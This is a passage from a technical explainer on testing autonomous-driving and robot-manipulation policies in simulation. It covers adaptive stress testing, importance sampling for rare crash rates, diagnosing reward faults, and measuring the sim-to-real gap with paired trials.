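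Later work suggests that training an agent with varied partners helps if they vary in the right way. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes CoMeDi, a method that trains an agent with partners who follow deliberately different conventions. In a study with 25 people, its agent was the only one to beat the average score of people playing with an expert human partner in the ring-shaped kitchen. This result was for a single kitchen and was only just significant (p = 0.045). In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), an agent trained with varied partners by another method, FCP, was paired with a player who wanted to cook tomato soup. The agent kept adding onions, and the mixed soups were worthless. Its training partners had differed in skill or habits but not in what they wanted to cook, which left it unprepared for this player.

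Self-play has since been used to train driving policies on a far larger scale, with a similar weakness. Distelzweig and colleagues trained driving policies for 100 billion steps. The policy with the simpler reward almost never caused a collision when it drove among copies of itself. Among IDM drivers, its collision rate was about ten times as high and didn't steadily improve with more training. The table gives scores out of 100 on the busy scenes.

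| Simulated drivers | Self-play policy | SMART | PDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play policy | 59.5 | 33.3 | 29.1 |
| SMART | 48.5 | 36.2 | 30.4 |
| IDM | 46.7 | 27.7 | 24.0 |
| Replayed recordings | 38.8 | 37.7 | 20.6 |

One remedy is to vary the reward weights during self-play so that the copies drive in many styles. Distelzweig and colleagues report that a system called GigaFlow achieved robust driving this way, using 1.6 billion km of simulated practice. Another remedy is to add human data. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, a small amount raised the realism score of self-play drivers from 0.68 to 0.725, and adding more made hardly any difference.

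Testers can also evaluate a policy among simulated people of a different kind from those it trained with. The self-play policy leads SMART by 26 points when the other drivers are copies of itself, but by only one point when they are replayed from recordings. Neither figure predicts the lead on a real road, since copies favour the self-play policy and replay probably favours SMART, which learned from similar recordings. But a developer who ran only the test with copies would have no reason to doubt the 26-point lead.

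## Searching simulation for rare failures

Most simulated runs with a good policy are uneventful, however realistic the simulated people are. If a car crashes on one merge in a million, a tester who simulates 100,000 random merges has a 90% chance of seeing no crash. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial truck planner 2,000 times without a collision.

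Testers steer the simulation towards rare failures, and how they search depends on what they want to know. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating how often failures occur. An engineer repairing a car needs examples of crashes, but someone deciding whether to release it needs the crash rate. Examples alone don't give that rate, because a search steered towards crashes could find fifty in an afternoon whether the car crashes every thousand miles or every billion.

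### Adaptive stress testing

In *adaptive stress testing*, a second program controls the uncertain parts of the scene, such as how a pedestrian moves, and learns by trial and error to make the car fail. Engineers first used the method on collision-avoidance systems for aircraft. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph. At every step the program chose the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian. It received:

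- 0 points for a collision
- −10,000 points if the run ended without one, and another −1,000 for each metre between car and pedestrian
- −log(1 + M) points for every other step, where M measures how unusual the chosen action was

M is roughly the number of standard deviations between an action and the average. The penalty is 0.7 points for an action one standard deviation away and 2.4 points for an action ten away. The distance term guides the program towards near misses before it has found a crash. The penalty then favours the collision that requires the least unusual behaviour.

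In one scene, the program caused a collision with almost no strange behaviour, and its total penalty was only 1.7 points. The car's software ignored anyone who was not yet in the road, so when a pedestrian kept walking and stepped out, the car could not stop in time. Koren and colleagues suggest extending the car's sensing beyond the kerb. In a second scene, the pedestrian started 2 m closer to the road. That collision gives the car's designer nothing to fix, because the program had to turn the pedestrian towards the car to cause it, and the penalty was 62 points.

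Other search methods vary whole scenes. A genetic algorithm, for instance, runs a batch of random scenes, keeps the ones that came closest to failure, alters and combines them, and repeats. For a robot arm that hands over cups, a scene might be defined by when the person reaches out, how fast their hand moves and when they let go.

### Pedestrians who run at the car

Without the penalty for unlikely behaviour, a pedestrian who sprints into a stationary car scores as well as one who steps off the kerb without looking. The search will tend to return sprinters, because no amount of good driving can stop them. The penalty lowers their score but doesn't rule them out. In Koren and colleagues' scheme, 100 steps of behaviour ten standard deviations from the average lose about 240 points, while failing to cause a collision loses at least 10,000. The program will therefore return a collision, however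 implausible, if the alternative is no collision.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, saw this happen with a similar penalty in place. They simulated two cars and two pedestrians at a crossing, and counted a failure when a car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or the other car. In all 25 failures the search returned, the leading car had stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian then moved into the car.

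They tried two remedies. The first gave the search extra points for failures unlike those it had already found. With the same number of iterations, the search found 15 failures caused by pedestrians, four failures in which the leading car braked too little, and six failures in which the second car followed too closely.

The second remedy counted a collision only if the car had broken the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a mathematical model of safe distances and proper responses. In a scene with one pedestrian, the search then found a car that failed to stop for someone directly in front of it because of errors in its sensor readings. This result is much more useful, but a fault rule can be too lenient. Under these rules, an action is improper only once a collision is imminent. A car that passes a school gate too fast and then brakes perfectly is therefore not at fault, even though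 most parents would object to its speed.

Making the penalty much larger doesn't solve the problem either. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* that a program rewarded for likely actions may learn to take only likely actions and never find a failure.

### Searches on a commercial truck

Most of this work used very simple driving software, but Warner and colleagues applied two searches to a commercial planner from Torc Robotics, in a scene where a vehicle cuts in ahead of a truck. The searches kept the other vehicle's behaviour fixed and varied only the error in the truck's estimate of its position.

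One search was adaptive stress testing. The other, DiFS, trains a diffusion model, which learns to generate new examples resembling its training data. It tries a batch of error sequences, keeps the 30% that brought the truck closest to the other vehicle, retrains the model on those, and repeats. After about 1,000 training runs each, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 95% of 300 runs, and DiFS in 3% of 300.

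The 95% measures how good the search is at causing collisions, not how often the truck would crash on a road. Adaptive stress testing also tended to repeat one pattern of errors, and its patterns were far less probable than those DiFS found. Nine varied and fairly likely collisions may well be more useful to an engineer than 280 similar and unlikely ones. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) applies the same approach to a simulated four-way junction, where a single model can generate sensor errors for different starting positions of the traffic.

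Warner and colleagues classed four of the nine DiFS collisions as unavoidable because preventing them would have required braking harder than 7 m/s², more than the truck could manage. They attributed the other five to the planner. This classification depends on when the tester measures the required braking. A truck closing at 10 m/s on a vehicle 20 m ahead needs to brake at 2.5 m/s² to avoid it. If the planner does nothing for 1.5 seconds, the truck needs 10 m/s², and a tester measuring at that point would class the collision as unavoidable even though the planner could have prevented it by braking earlier.

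Searches can also compare two versions of a policy. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) describes a differential form that looks for scenes in which one system fails and another doesn't. A developer could run it after each software update to find traffic merges that the old version handled and the new one doesn't.

Simulation searches can also find efficiency failures, although few people have looked for them. Stocco (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, describes a search for traffic that makes an electric car waste energy by constantly speeding up and slowing down. This search can also return scenes that drain the battery for trivial reasons. Similarly, a search for the longest wait on a slip road would find a motorway so full that nobody could merge. To exclude such cases, the tester could count only the waits during which a competent driver would have found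 a gap.

### Estimating how often failures occur

To estimate a failure rate p from random runs, the tester divides the number of failures by the number of runs, N. The expected number of failures is Np, and chance makes the count vary by about √(Np). The relative error is therefore

√(Np) / Np = 1 / √(Np)

A 10% error requires Np = 100, or a hundred failures. At one failure per million runs, that takes about 100 million runs.

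*Importance sampling* reduces this number by making failures more common in the test and correcting for it afterwards. Write P(x) for the probability of a run x in ordinary traffic and q(x) for its probability in the test. Each failure then counts as W(x) = P(x)/q(x) instead of 1, and the estimate is

p ≈ (1/N) × (sum of W(x) over the runs that failed)

Suppose drivers look away at the crucial moment on one merge in 1,000, and the car crashes on one in 1,000 of those merges and on no others. The overall crash rate is one in a million. If the tester makes the driver look away in every run, crashes become 1,000 times as common, so the tester gives each one a weight of 1/1,000. In 100,000 runs the tester expects 100 crashes, which gives an estimate of one in a million with a standard error of about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need 1,000 times as many runs for the same precision.

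This calculation assumes that every crash has the same weight. Suppose the car also crashes on one merge in a million when the driver is paying attention, so the true rate is about two in a million. A test that includes only distracted drivers cannot reveal this second kind of crash. The estimate is correct on average only if q(x) is above zero for every possible run that ends in a crash.

The tester could make the driver attentive in half the runs, which satisfies that condition but doesn't help much. In 100,000 runs, there is still a 95% chance that no attentive driver is involved in a crash, and the estimate is then near one in a million. Most of the remaining cases have one such crash, whose weight of about 2 raises the estimate to about 21 in a million. The estimate is right on average over many repetitions, but nearly every individual test gives either about half the true rate or about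 ten times the true rate.

The calculation also depends on the tester knowing how often people behave in each way. If drivers really look away on one merge in 100, the crash rate from distraction is ten times the estimate, and extra simulation won't reveal the mistake.

### What importance sampling has achieved

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to a simulated 2 km stretch of motorway in California. The tested car shared the road with five others, driven by models trained to imitate recorded traffic. The search could change the cars' starting positions, headings and speeds, as well as 404 parameters in the network that controlled the other five cars. The paper defined a dangerous event as a very low time to collision, rather than a crash. After each batch of runs, the search shifted its sampling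 towards scenarios similar to the most dangerous few per cent.

For one policy, 100,000 weighted runs gave an estimate of 19.8 runs per million in which the time to collision fell below 0.14 s, with a standard error of 8.9. The same number of random runs gave an estimate of 20 per million, with a standard error of 14.1. Across all the experiments, the search produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random sampling.

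That is far short of the thousandfold gain in the merging example, and the comparison leaves out the 500,000 runs it took to learn where to sample for this policy. If O'Kelly and colleagues had used all 600,000 runs on random scenes, the standard error would have been about 4.5 per million, half the error they got. The search makes more sense when the event is rarer or when testers can reuse its results. O'Kelly and colleagues reused its settings for a camera-based policy, where learning took only 20,000 runs and dangerous events became up to 18 times as common.

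*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) reported much larger gains. In its simulated traffic, the other vehicles nearly always behave as recorded drivers do. At selected moments, the vehicle that poses the greatest danger to the tested car makes a hostile move, such as a sharp cut-in, with a probability learned by a neural network.

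Training this network is difficult because ordinary driving contains almost no information about crashes. *Dense reinforcement learning* deletes the moments when no crash is close and joins the remaining ones together. In a demonstration where the network only had to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network learned to cause crashes, while ordinary reinforcement learning, trained on all the time steps, failed to.

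When the goal is to estimate crash rates, the training penalises crashes that carry large weights, because large weights make the estimate erratic. Feng and colleagues then counted how many tests were needed for the 90% confidence interval to fall within 30% of the estimate.

| Setting | Tests in ordinary traffic | Tests in trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 |
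| Three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Physical motorway track | 25 million | 156 |
| Physical urban track | 21 million | 117 |

In the track tests, a real car running Autoware responded to virtual vehicles. The counts cover only the tests, not the training of the traffic, but traffic trained for the first setting also worked on a second driving policy without retraining.

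On the two-lane motorway, the trained traffic raised the crash rate from 0.158 to 3,210 per million tests, a factor of about 20,000, but reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of only 2,100. The tests had unequal weights, so 91,000 were needed instead of the roughly 9,000 that would have been enough with equal weights. A check against 234 million tests in ordinary traffic gave matching rates for each type of crash.

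Feng and colleagues also tried collecting the training data with the same strategy that the network was learning. Crashes became steadily more common during training, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low. A developer who judged the test by how many crashes it produced would have chosen this less accurate version.

The method also treats recorded traffic as ground truth. Feng and colleagues varied the vehicles and the road layout but left out weather and other conditions. If drivers treat an automated car differently from the human drivers in the recordings, even a very precise estimate will be wrong. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) notes that real testing programmes rarely have an explicit model of how probable each scene is. It instead draws scenes from a generative model and calculates the weights from a danger score. The estimate is relative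 to the scenes that model produces, so someone still has to check the model against real traffic.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

A crash in simulation can come from the simulator, the car's perception, incomplete training or the objective, and each needs a different fix. A simulator can repeat a scene exactly, so the tester can change one thing at a time and see whether the crash still happens.

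It makes sense to rule out the simulator as the cause of a failure first. Stocco reports that failures are more often valid when two simulators agree on them. Agreement is weaker evidence if both simulators leave out the same thing, such as tyre slip. The tester should also check whether a simulated driver, such as the replayed van, was at fault. These checks don't establish whether the failure recurs with a physical car.

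To check perception, the tester can replace the policy's sensor readings with the true positions of everything around it. If the crash disappears, a perception error contributed to it. Warner and colleagues looked for patterns in the errors that had caused 300 collisions. Errors along the road fell into three groups and mattered more than sideways errors, and the patterns caused collisions again when applied to similar scenes. Even when removing the error prevents the crash, the objective may also be at fault. If a car crashes because it misjudged a distance by half a metre, its objective may have allowed too small a gap.

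If the crash remains, the tester has to separate a bad objective from incomplete training, which is possible when there is an explicit reward. Suppose the reward gives 2.6 for merging early, 1.4 for waiting for a larger gap and −50 for a crash. The crash scores terribly, which might suggest that the reward is fine and the policy simply hasn't learned it. But the policy had to choose before it knew how the merge would end, so the tester should compare averages. If merging early leads to a crash 1% of the time in situations that look the same to the car, it scores

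0.99 × 2.6 − 0.01 × 50 ≈ 2.1

This is more than 1.4, so the policy is choosing the action with the higher average reward, and the fault is in the reward itself. If merging early leads to a crash 10% of the time, its average is about −2.7. Waiting then has the higher average, and more training might fix the policy. The crash percentages have to come from ordinary traffic, because a search makes dangerous drivers far too common. A tester who used the search's own crash frequencies could blame the training for a fault in the reward.

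With an implicit objective, developers can add examples of the failed scene and retrain. If the crash disappears, they still won't know whether the policy had learned the wrong priority or its training data had contained no such scene.

### Searching for faults in the reward

In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the Context of Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards except the manual checks of Knox and colleagues. They consider it impractical to check by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour in a task as complex as driving. As a first step towards automating these checks, they propose using programs that generate critical scenarios.

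One example is a car behind an obstacle that blocks its lane. If the reward subtracts one point for each second of waiting and 100 for a collision, hitting the obstacle scores better than waiting once the expected wait exceeds 100 seconds. An examiner might not think to test such a long wait, but a search that varied how long the obstacle stayed could find the failure. The examiner could then compare the scores for colliding and waiting to confirm that the reward was the cause.

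Abouelazm and colleagues don't test the proposal, but running a trained policy through such a search could reveal faults that randomly chosen comparisons miss. The policy has to be well trained for this to work. A partly trained policy may keep the car waiting behind the obstacle forever because it hasn't yet learned that crashing brings a higher reward, so developers need to repeat the search as training continues.

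## Measuring how far simulation results carry over to the real world

Suppose a team's weighted simulations show that a car crashes on one merge in a million, with an error of 10%. That figure describes a simulated car among simulated drivers. To check whether it holds for the physical car, developers use *paired trials*, in which they run the same situation once in simulation and once physically, then compare the outcomes. Physical trials are slow, so developers usually have only a few dozen pairs.

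### Perception, actuation and behaviour

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) divides the sim-to-real gap into perception, actuation and behaviour. The *perception gap* is the difference between what simulated and real sensors record. The *actuation gap* is the difference in how the simulated and physical machines move given the same command. Both contribute to the *behaviour gap*, the difference in what the whole system does.

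*Cam2Sim* (2026) gives an example of the perception gap. A driving system did not complete any of its three runs of a scenario with raw camera images from the CARLA simulator, but it completed all three with images rendered from a reconstruction of the real scene. Three runs per setting is a small sample, but the images were what changed, so they are the likely cause of the difference.

Policies that control robot arms can be just as sensitive to appearance. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) found that the policy Octo-Base never succeeded when the simulated arm had its default colours, but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one recoloured arm. Another policy, RT-1-X, was much less affected. To check whether the simulator caused this difference, they wrapped the physical arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base was again the more sensitive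 of the two.

Lambertenghi and colleagues measured the actuation gap by sending the same steering commands to a small physical car and its simulated copy. Averaged over several steering angles, the physical car's turning radius was 1.79 m to the left and 1.14 m to the right. The simulated car's was about 0.98 m in both directions. A planner tuned on the simulated car would plan left turns far tighter than the physical car can make.

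The same car also behaved differently in simulation and in the real world. When a neural network steered it, the car drove around two obstacles in all five physical runs but left the road in all five simulated runs.

Arango, Gutiérrez-Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing Sim2Real Gaps* that the car's computer can also make results differ from simulation. Simulations often run on a powerful server, while a car may have to rely on a smaller onboard computer that takes longer to reach each decision. At 28 m/s, an extra delay of 0.1 s means the car travels another 2.8 m before it reacts.

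Arango and colleagues compare recordings of speed, steering and other signals by their *maximum normalised cross-correlation*, which is the best match found when one recording is shifted in time against the other. *Sim-to-real transfer and reality gap modeling in model predictive control* (2023) used this measure to compare a path-following controller in CARLA and in real traffic. The measure shows whether two recordings have the same shape, but the shifting can hide a constant delay, and the normalisation can hide braking that is half as hard as it should be. Both faults matter in a merge, so a tester should also compare the actual distances and times.

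### One small car in four settings

Lambertenghi and colleagues ran the small car's driving software in four settings:

- *Software simulation*, where the car and its sensor data are both simulated.
- *Vehicle in the loop*, where the physical car moves but its software receives simulated sensor data.
- *Mixed reality*, where the physical car uses its own sensors and the simulator draws extra objects into their data.
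- *Real driving*, where nothing is simulated.

Motion-capture cameras tracked the car so the simulator could keep its virtual copy in the same position. The researchers tested two driving systems. One was a neural network, trained to imitate 50 laps of recorded driving, that turned camera images directly into driving commands. The other was a modular system that used separate components to detect obstacles with a depth sensor, plan a path and follow it.

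Of the study's 311 test runs, 126 tested the complete driving systems, 95 tested how the car moved and 90 tested what its sensors recorded. The easy layout had two obstacles on straight sections, while the hard layout had one on a bend and another just after it. A third layout was in a different room with a more cluttered background. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car off the road.

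| Driving system and layout | Real driving | Software simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Network, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Network, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |
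| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 |

Simulation predicted failures perfectly on the easy layout, but on the hard layout it overestimated failures for one system and underestimated them for the other. A developer who tested only the easy layout would have missed both errors.

The network failed on the hard layout in simulation but not in real driving. Using the physical car with simulated images removed nearly all of the simulator's errors in movement, but the network still failed every run, which suggests that the images caused the failures. On a standard scale of image similarity, where 1 means identical, the simulated images of obstacles scored 0.21 against the real ones. The mixed-reality images scored 0.93, and the network drove normally with them.

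The modular system's failures were more dangerous because software simulation missed all of them. When Lambertenghi and colleagues bypassed the depth sensor and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, the physical car completed all eight runs. This showed that the planner worked and that the simulated sensor had been more accurate than the real one. The vehicle-in-the-loop tests produced two failures, but in different places from the real ones, so an engineer investigating them would have looked at the wrong part of the track. The mixed-reality failures matched the real ones much more closely.

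In the new room, the network went off the road in every real run, after completing 37% of the track on average. In software simulation it finished every time, probably because the simulator didn't reproduce the unfamiliar background. In the other room the network had driven worse in simulation than in reality, so no fixed discount on the simulated results could have corrected the errors for both rooms.

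With so few runs, the difference between two failures in eight and four in eight could easily be chance, though five out of five against none out of five is much harder to attribute to chance. Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator's images were not fully photorealistic, which may have exaggerated the gap, and that a toy-sized car on simple tracks leaves out some of the physics of a full-size one. They ran the driving software on the same workstation in every setting, so the results exclude any delay from a slower onboard computer.

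In mixed reality, the simulator has to draw each object exactly where a real one would appear, and this became harder with distance. The overlap between inserted and real obstacles in the camera image was 0.81 for a single obstacle 40 cm away, and 0.68 at 160 cm. With two obstacles side by side, it fell from 0.75 to 0.29. A car on a motorway has to react to vehicles a hundred metres away, so this alignment would need checking again at that scale.

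### How people drive in a simulator

The obstacles in those tests stood still, but a merge also depends on how people behave. Developers often study people in driving simulators, either to collect demonstrations or to see how well a driver takes over from an automated car.

In *Mind the Gap*, Rebling, Alphan and Nenninger (2026) checked how closely people's driving in a simulator resembles driving on a road. They took lane changes, cut-ins and curves from exiD, a collection of vehicle paths that drones recorded above German motorways, and rebuilt them in CARLA. Then 25 people drove through these scenes in a simulator.

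The drivers responded to sudden events much as people do in real traffic. When another car cut in ahead, they braked realistically 89% of the time. Simple lane changes also closely matched the recorded ones. Manoeuvres that required planning were the least realistic. The drivers started them 27 frames too early on average, which would be about a second at 25 frames per second, and 26% of the time they didn't carry them out at all.

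Rebling and colleagues largely blame the simulator's narrow field of view and lack of a rear view. That makes sense, because drivers have trouble choosing a gap in traffic they can't see. The simulator may therefore be good enough for testing how quickly drivers brake, but not whether they move over in time to let someone in.

A robot that learns from merges demonstrated in this simulator can't distinguish a person who stayed in lane because they had no mirror from one who dislikes changing lanes. The weights in its learned objective would then reflect the missing mirror view as well as drivers' preferences.

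### Ranking policies and predicting their success

A developer might judge a simulator by whether it ranks policies correctly or by whether it predicts how often each policy will fail. A correct ranking is enough to choose between two versions of a policy, but deciding whether the better version is safe enough to release requires a prediction of its failure rate.

Li and colleagues were explicitly aiming for correct rankings. Their collection of simulated tasks, called SIMPLER, recreates common laboratory tests for two types of robot arm. They measured ranking errors with the *mean maximum rank violation*. For policies i and j with physical success rates Rᵢ and Rⱼ, the violation is

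|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator puts them in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise

The measure averages each policy's largest violation over all the policies. A score of zero means the simulator made no ranking errors. Swapping two policies that succeed 40% and 35% of the time gives a score of 0.05, while swapping two that succeed 90% and 30% of the time gives 0.60.

In tests of six policies on three kinds of task with one of the robots, SIMPLER had an average violation of 0.056, and its success rates had a correlation of 0.92 with the physical ones. Li and colleagues also tried an open-loop test, which ranked the policies by how closely their actions matched recorded ones. This predicted the physical results much less well than running the policies in closed loop, with an average violation of 0.375 and a correlation of 0.31.

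The predicted success rates were less accurate. On drawer tasks, simulated and physical success rates differed by an average of 13.6 percentage points even with the best visual settings. Partial improvements to the images could widen the gap. It was 27.2 points with no visual matching, and rose to 32.8 points when the drawer and arm matched their real appearance but the background remained artificial. Li and colleagues suspect that this inconsistency disrupted the policies' behavior.

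Later simulators show how much the ability to rank policies can differ from the ability to predict their real-world performance. *SimFoundry* (2026) tested three policies on stacking dishes. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) tested five on a cheap desktop arm, using the same 45 arrangements of objects in simulation and on a real table. Four of these learned only from simulated demonstrations. The fifth uses a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to write control code and one of the other four policies, Galaxea 0.5, to grasp objects.

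| Test | Policy | Physical success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking dishes | π0.5 | 100% | 64% |
| Stacking dishes | π0 | 100% | 34% |
| Stacking dishes | GR00T N1.6 | 40% | 0% |
| Desktop arm | GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 64% | 84% |
| Desktop arm | Galaxea 0.5 | 53% | 67% |
| Desktop arm | GR00T N1.7 | 24% | 56% |
| Desktop arm | π0.5 | 18% | 49% |
| Desktop arm | MolmoAct2 | 16% | 24% |

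Both simulators had a rank violation of zero, although the dish simulator made every policy look far worse than it was and the desktop simulator made every policy look better. Hickok recommends treating simulated success as an upper bound on physical success. Simulated success was an upper bound for all five of his policies, but not for the dish-stacking policies.

A developer also can't measure the error for one policy and apply it to the next. Galaxea 0.5 did 13 points worse on the physical arm than in simulation. Subtracting 13 points from GR00T N1.7's simulated score would predict 43% success, nearly double the true figure. One cause was that the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and easier to knock over. GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated trials, but in only three of nine physical ones. The effect of such a mismatch depends on how each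 policy moves, so a policy with a new learned objective needs its own paired trials.

Hickok's perfect ranking is also uncertain, because the two weakest policies succeeded in eight and seven physical trials out of 45, and a couple more successes for MolmoAct2 would have reversed their order. He also notes that a ranking result may not hold in a different setup. He cites a later comparison, with five policies and 1,115 physical runs, in which SIMPLER's ranking agreed only weakly with the real one.

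The success rates also don't account for speed. The simulator pauses while the language model runs, and in the physical tests, the time the arm held still waiting for the model didn't count toward the time limit. A typical physical attempt took 197 seconds with the language model and 38 seconds with Galaxea 0.5 alone. That difference would matter more to someone waiting to be handed a cup than the 11-point gap in success.

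Other results are also mixed. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) reports that simulation picked the better of two policies in eight of nine comparisons, but the simulated success rates were off by an average of 31 percentage points. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) found correlations of at least 0.897 between simulated and real performance, even with soft objects, which are hard to simulate.

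*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) uses a learned model instead of a physics engine. It also found strong correlations between simulated and real-world results, with slightly higher scores in simulation. The test situations came from the range the model had trained on, where a learned simulator should do best.

Most of these studies measure whether the robot completed its task. Safety results may carry over less well, because spilling, tipping and bumping depend on the details of contact. In *MANIGUARD*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that robots broke a safety rule in between 6% and 21% of the runs in which they completed their task, so success rate is a poor measure of safety even within one setting. Results from simulation agreed only partially with those from a physical arm, and they describe simulation as a useful but imperfect indication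 of real safety problems. They matched the physical scenes to the simulated ones only approximately, which may explain part of the disagreement. Even so, a simulator validated on success rates may not predict how often a robot spills something.

For cars, *COLA* (2023) cites an earlier comparison in which 62% of behaviours that were unsafe in simulation led to real crashes, and 93% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe in reality. *COLA* treats this as evidence that simulation transfers well, which seems generous. If a tester simulated 1,000 scenes and 50 looked unsafe, those rates would mean real crashes in 31 of the 50 and in about 66 of the 950 that looked safe, so the simulator would miss about twice as many crashes as it caught.

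### Using paired trials to correct the simulation

A biased simulator can still help to estimate a success rate if the developer measures the bias. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, describe a method for this called SureSim. The developer runs a small number of paired trials and a large number of additional simulations. In its simplest form, the estimate is

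real performance ≈ average of the additional simulations + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

Suppose a robot arm hands cups to people in 40 paired trials. It succeeds in 24 of the physical trials and 30 of the simulated ones, so simulation is too optimistic by 15 points. In 1,000 additional simulations, the arm succeeds 78% of the time. The estimate is

0.78 + (24/40 − 30/40) = 0.63

or 63%. A developer who relied on the 1,000 simulations alone would report 78% with a standard error of 1.3 points, which is very precise and probably wrong.

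The precision of the corrected estimate depends on how often the two halves of a pair disagree. Each pair contributes a difference of −1 if the arm succeeds only in simulation, +1 if it succeeds only physically, and 0 if the outcomes match. The variance of these differences is the share of pairs that disagree minus the square of the average difference. The standard error is then

√(variance of the differences / 40 + variance of the additional simulations / 1,000)

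Suppose simulation and reality disagree in eight of 40 paired trials, with seven successes only in simulation and one only in reality. The average difference, reality minus simulation, is −0.15, so the variance of the differences is 8/40 − 0.15² = 0.1775. If they instead disagree in 14 trials, with ten successes only in simulation and four only in reality, the totals are still 30 successes in simulation and 24 in reality, but the variance rises to 0.3275.

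| Evidence | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 physical trials alone | 0.24 | 0.077 |
| With simulation, 8 pairs disagree | 0.1775 | 0.068 |
| With simulation, 14 pairs disagree | 0.3275 | 0.091 |

With eight disagreements, the estimate is as precise as one from 52 physical trials, so simulation saves the developer 12 trials, or 23%. With 14 disagreements, the estimate is only as precise as one from 29 physical trials, so the developer would do better to ignore the simulator. The break-even point in this example is about ten disagreements.

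Even an unlimited number of simulations would lower the standard error in the better case only from 0.068 to 0.067, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 40 pairs.

### What SureSim saved, and where it failed

Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a physical arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They used confidence intervals that remain valid for small samples instead of the textbook standard error above. To make the pairs match, they used the same random seed in both halves of each pair. They also averaged the simulated result over 20 starting positions within a 2 cm square, because a tiny shift in an object's position can decide whether a grasp works.

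The researchers tested how well a policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate handled other objects. They used 60 objects tested both physically and in simulation, plus 700 tested only in simulation. Including the simulation results reduced the width of the confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. SureSim needed over 25% fewer physical trials than physical testing alone would have needed to get the same interval. For π0, a more general policy, the reduction was over 20%. The correlation between physical and simulated results was about 0.7 for the tomato policy and 0.59 for π0.

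Simulation gave no benefit when the researchers left out the hardest of the four starting positions in their test of π0. On the remaining three, the arm's average scores were close, at 0.98 out of 1 physically and 0.93 in simulation. But the simulated scores did not predict which objects would cause trouble, and their correlation with the physical scores was about −0.05. The differences between physical and simulated scores had a variance of 0.029, twice that of the physical scores, and adding simulations did not narrow the interval.

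This is discouraging for safety testing, because a policy that is nearly ready for release should almost always succeed. If failures are rare and equally common in both settings, this method helps only when the simulator also fails in more than half of the trials that fail physically. A simulator that matches the overall failure rate exactly but fails in different trials would make the estimate worse.

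Hickok's results show that a simulator can fail this test even when it ranks policies perfectly. In his 225 pairs, the robot succeeded only in simulation 57 times and only in reality 10 times. Averaged over the five policies, the variance of the differences is about 0.25, compared with 0.19 for the physical results alone. Applying the SureSim formula would therefore have made the estimated success rates less precise on average.

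A developer could instead use a technique called *control variates*, which gives the simulations less weight when they match the physical trials poorly. Badithela and colleagues tested a version of it on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. In some cases, the method's confidence intervals contained that answer less often than they should have. A developer using real data wouldn't know whether this was happening.

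SureSim also assumes that the paired trials and additional simulations are drawn at random from the same set of situations. Badithela and colleagues could only approximate this. They took the additional objects from an online library and removed those unlike any of the physical objects. If the remaining library objects were easier to grasp than the physical ones, the estimate would be too high even if the simulator were accurate.

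In the cup example, the developer can roughly check whether the additional simulations were as difficult as the paired ones by comparing success rates. The arm succeeded in 75% of the paired simulations and 78% of the additional ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If it had succeeded in 95% of the additional ones, the developer should suspect that those handovers were easier. The comparison can still miss differences that affect only physical handovers, such as cups that are wetter or heavier than those in the paired trials.

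### Waabi's claim about realism

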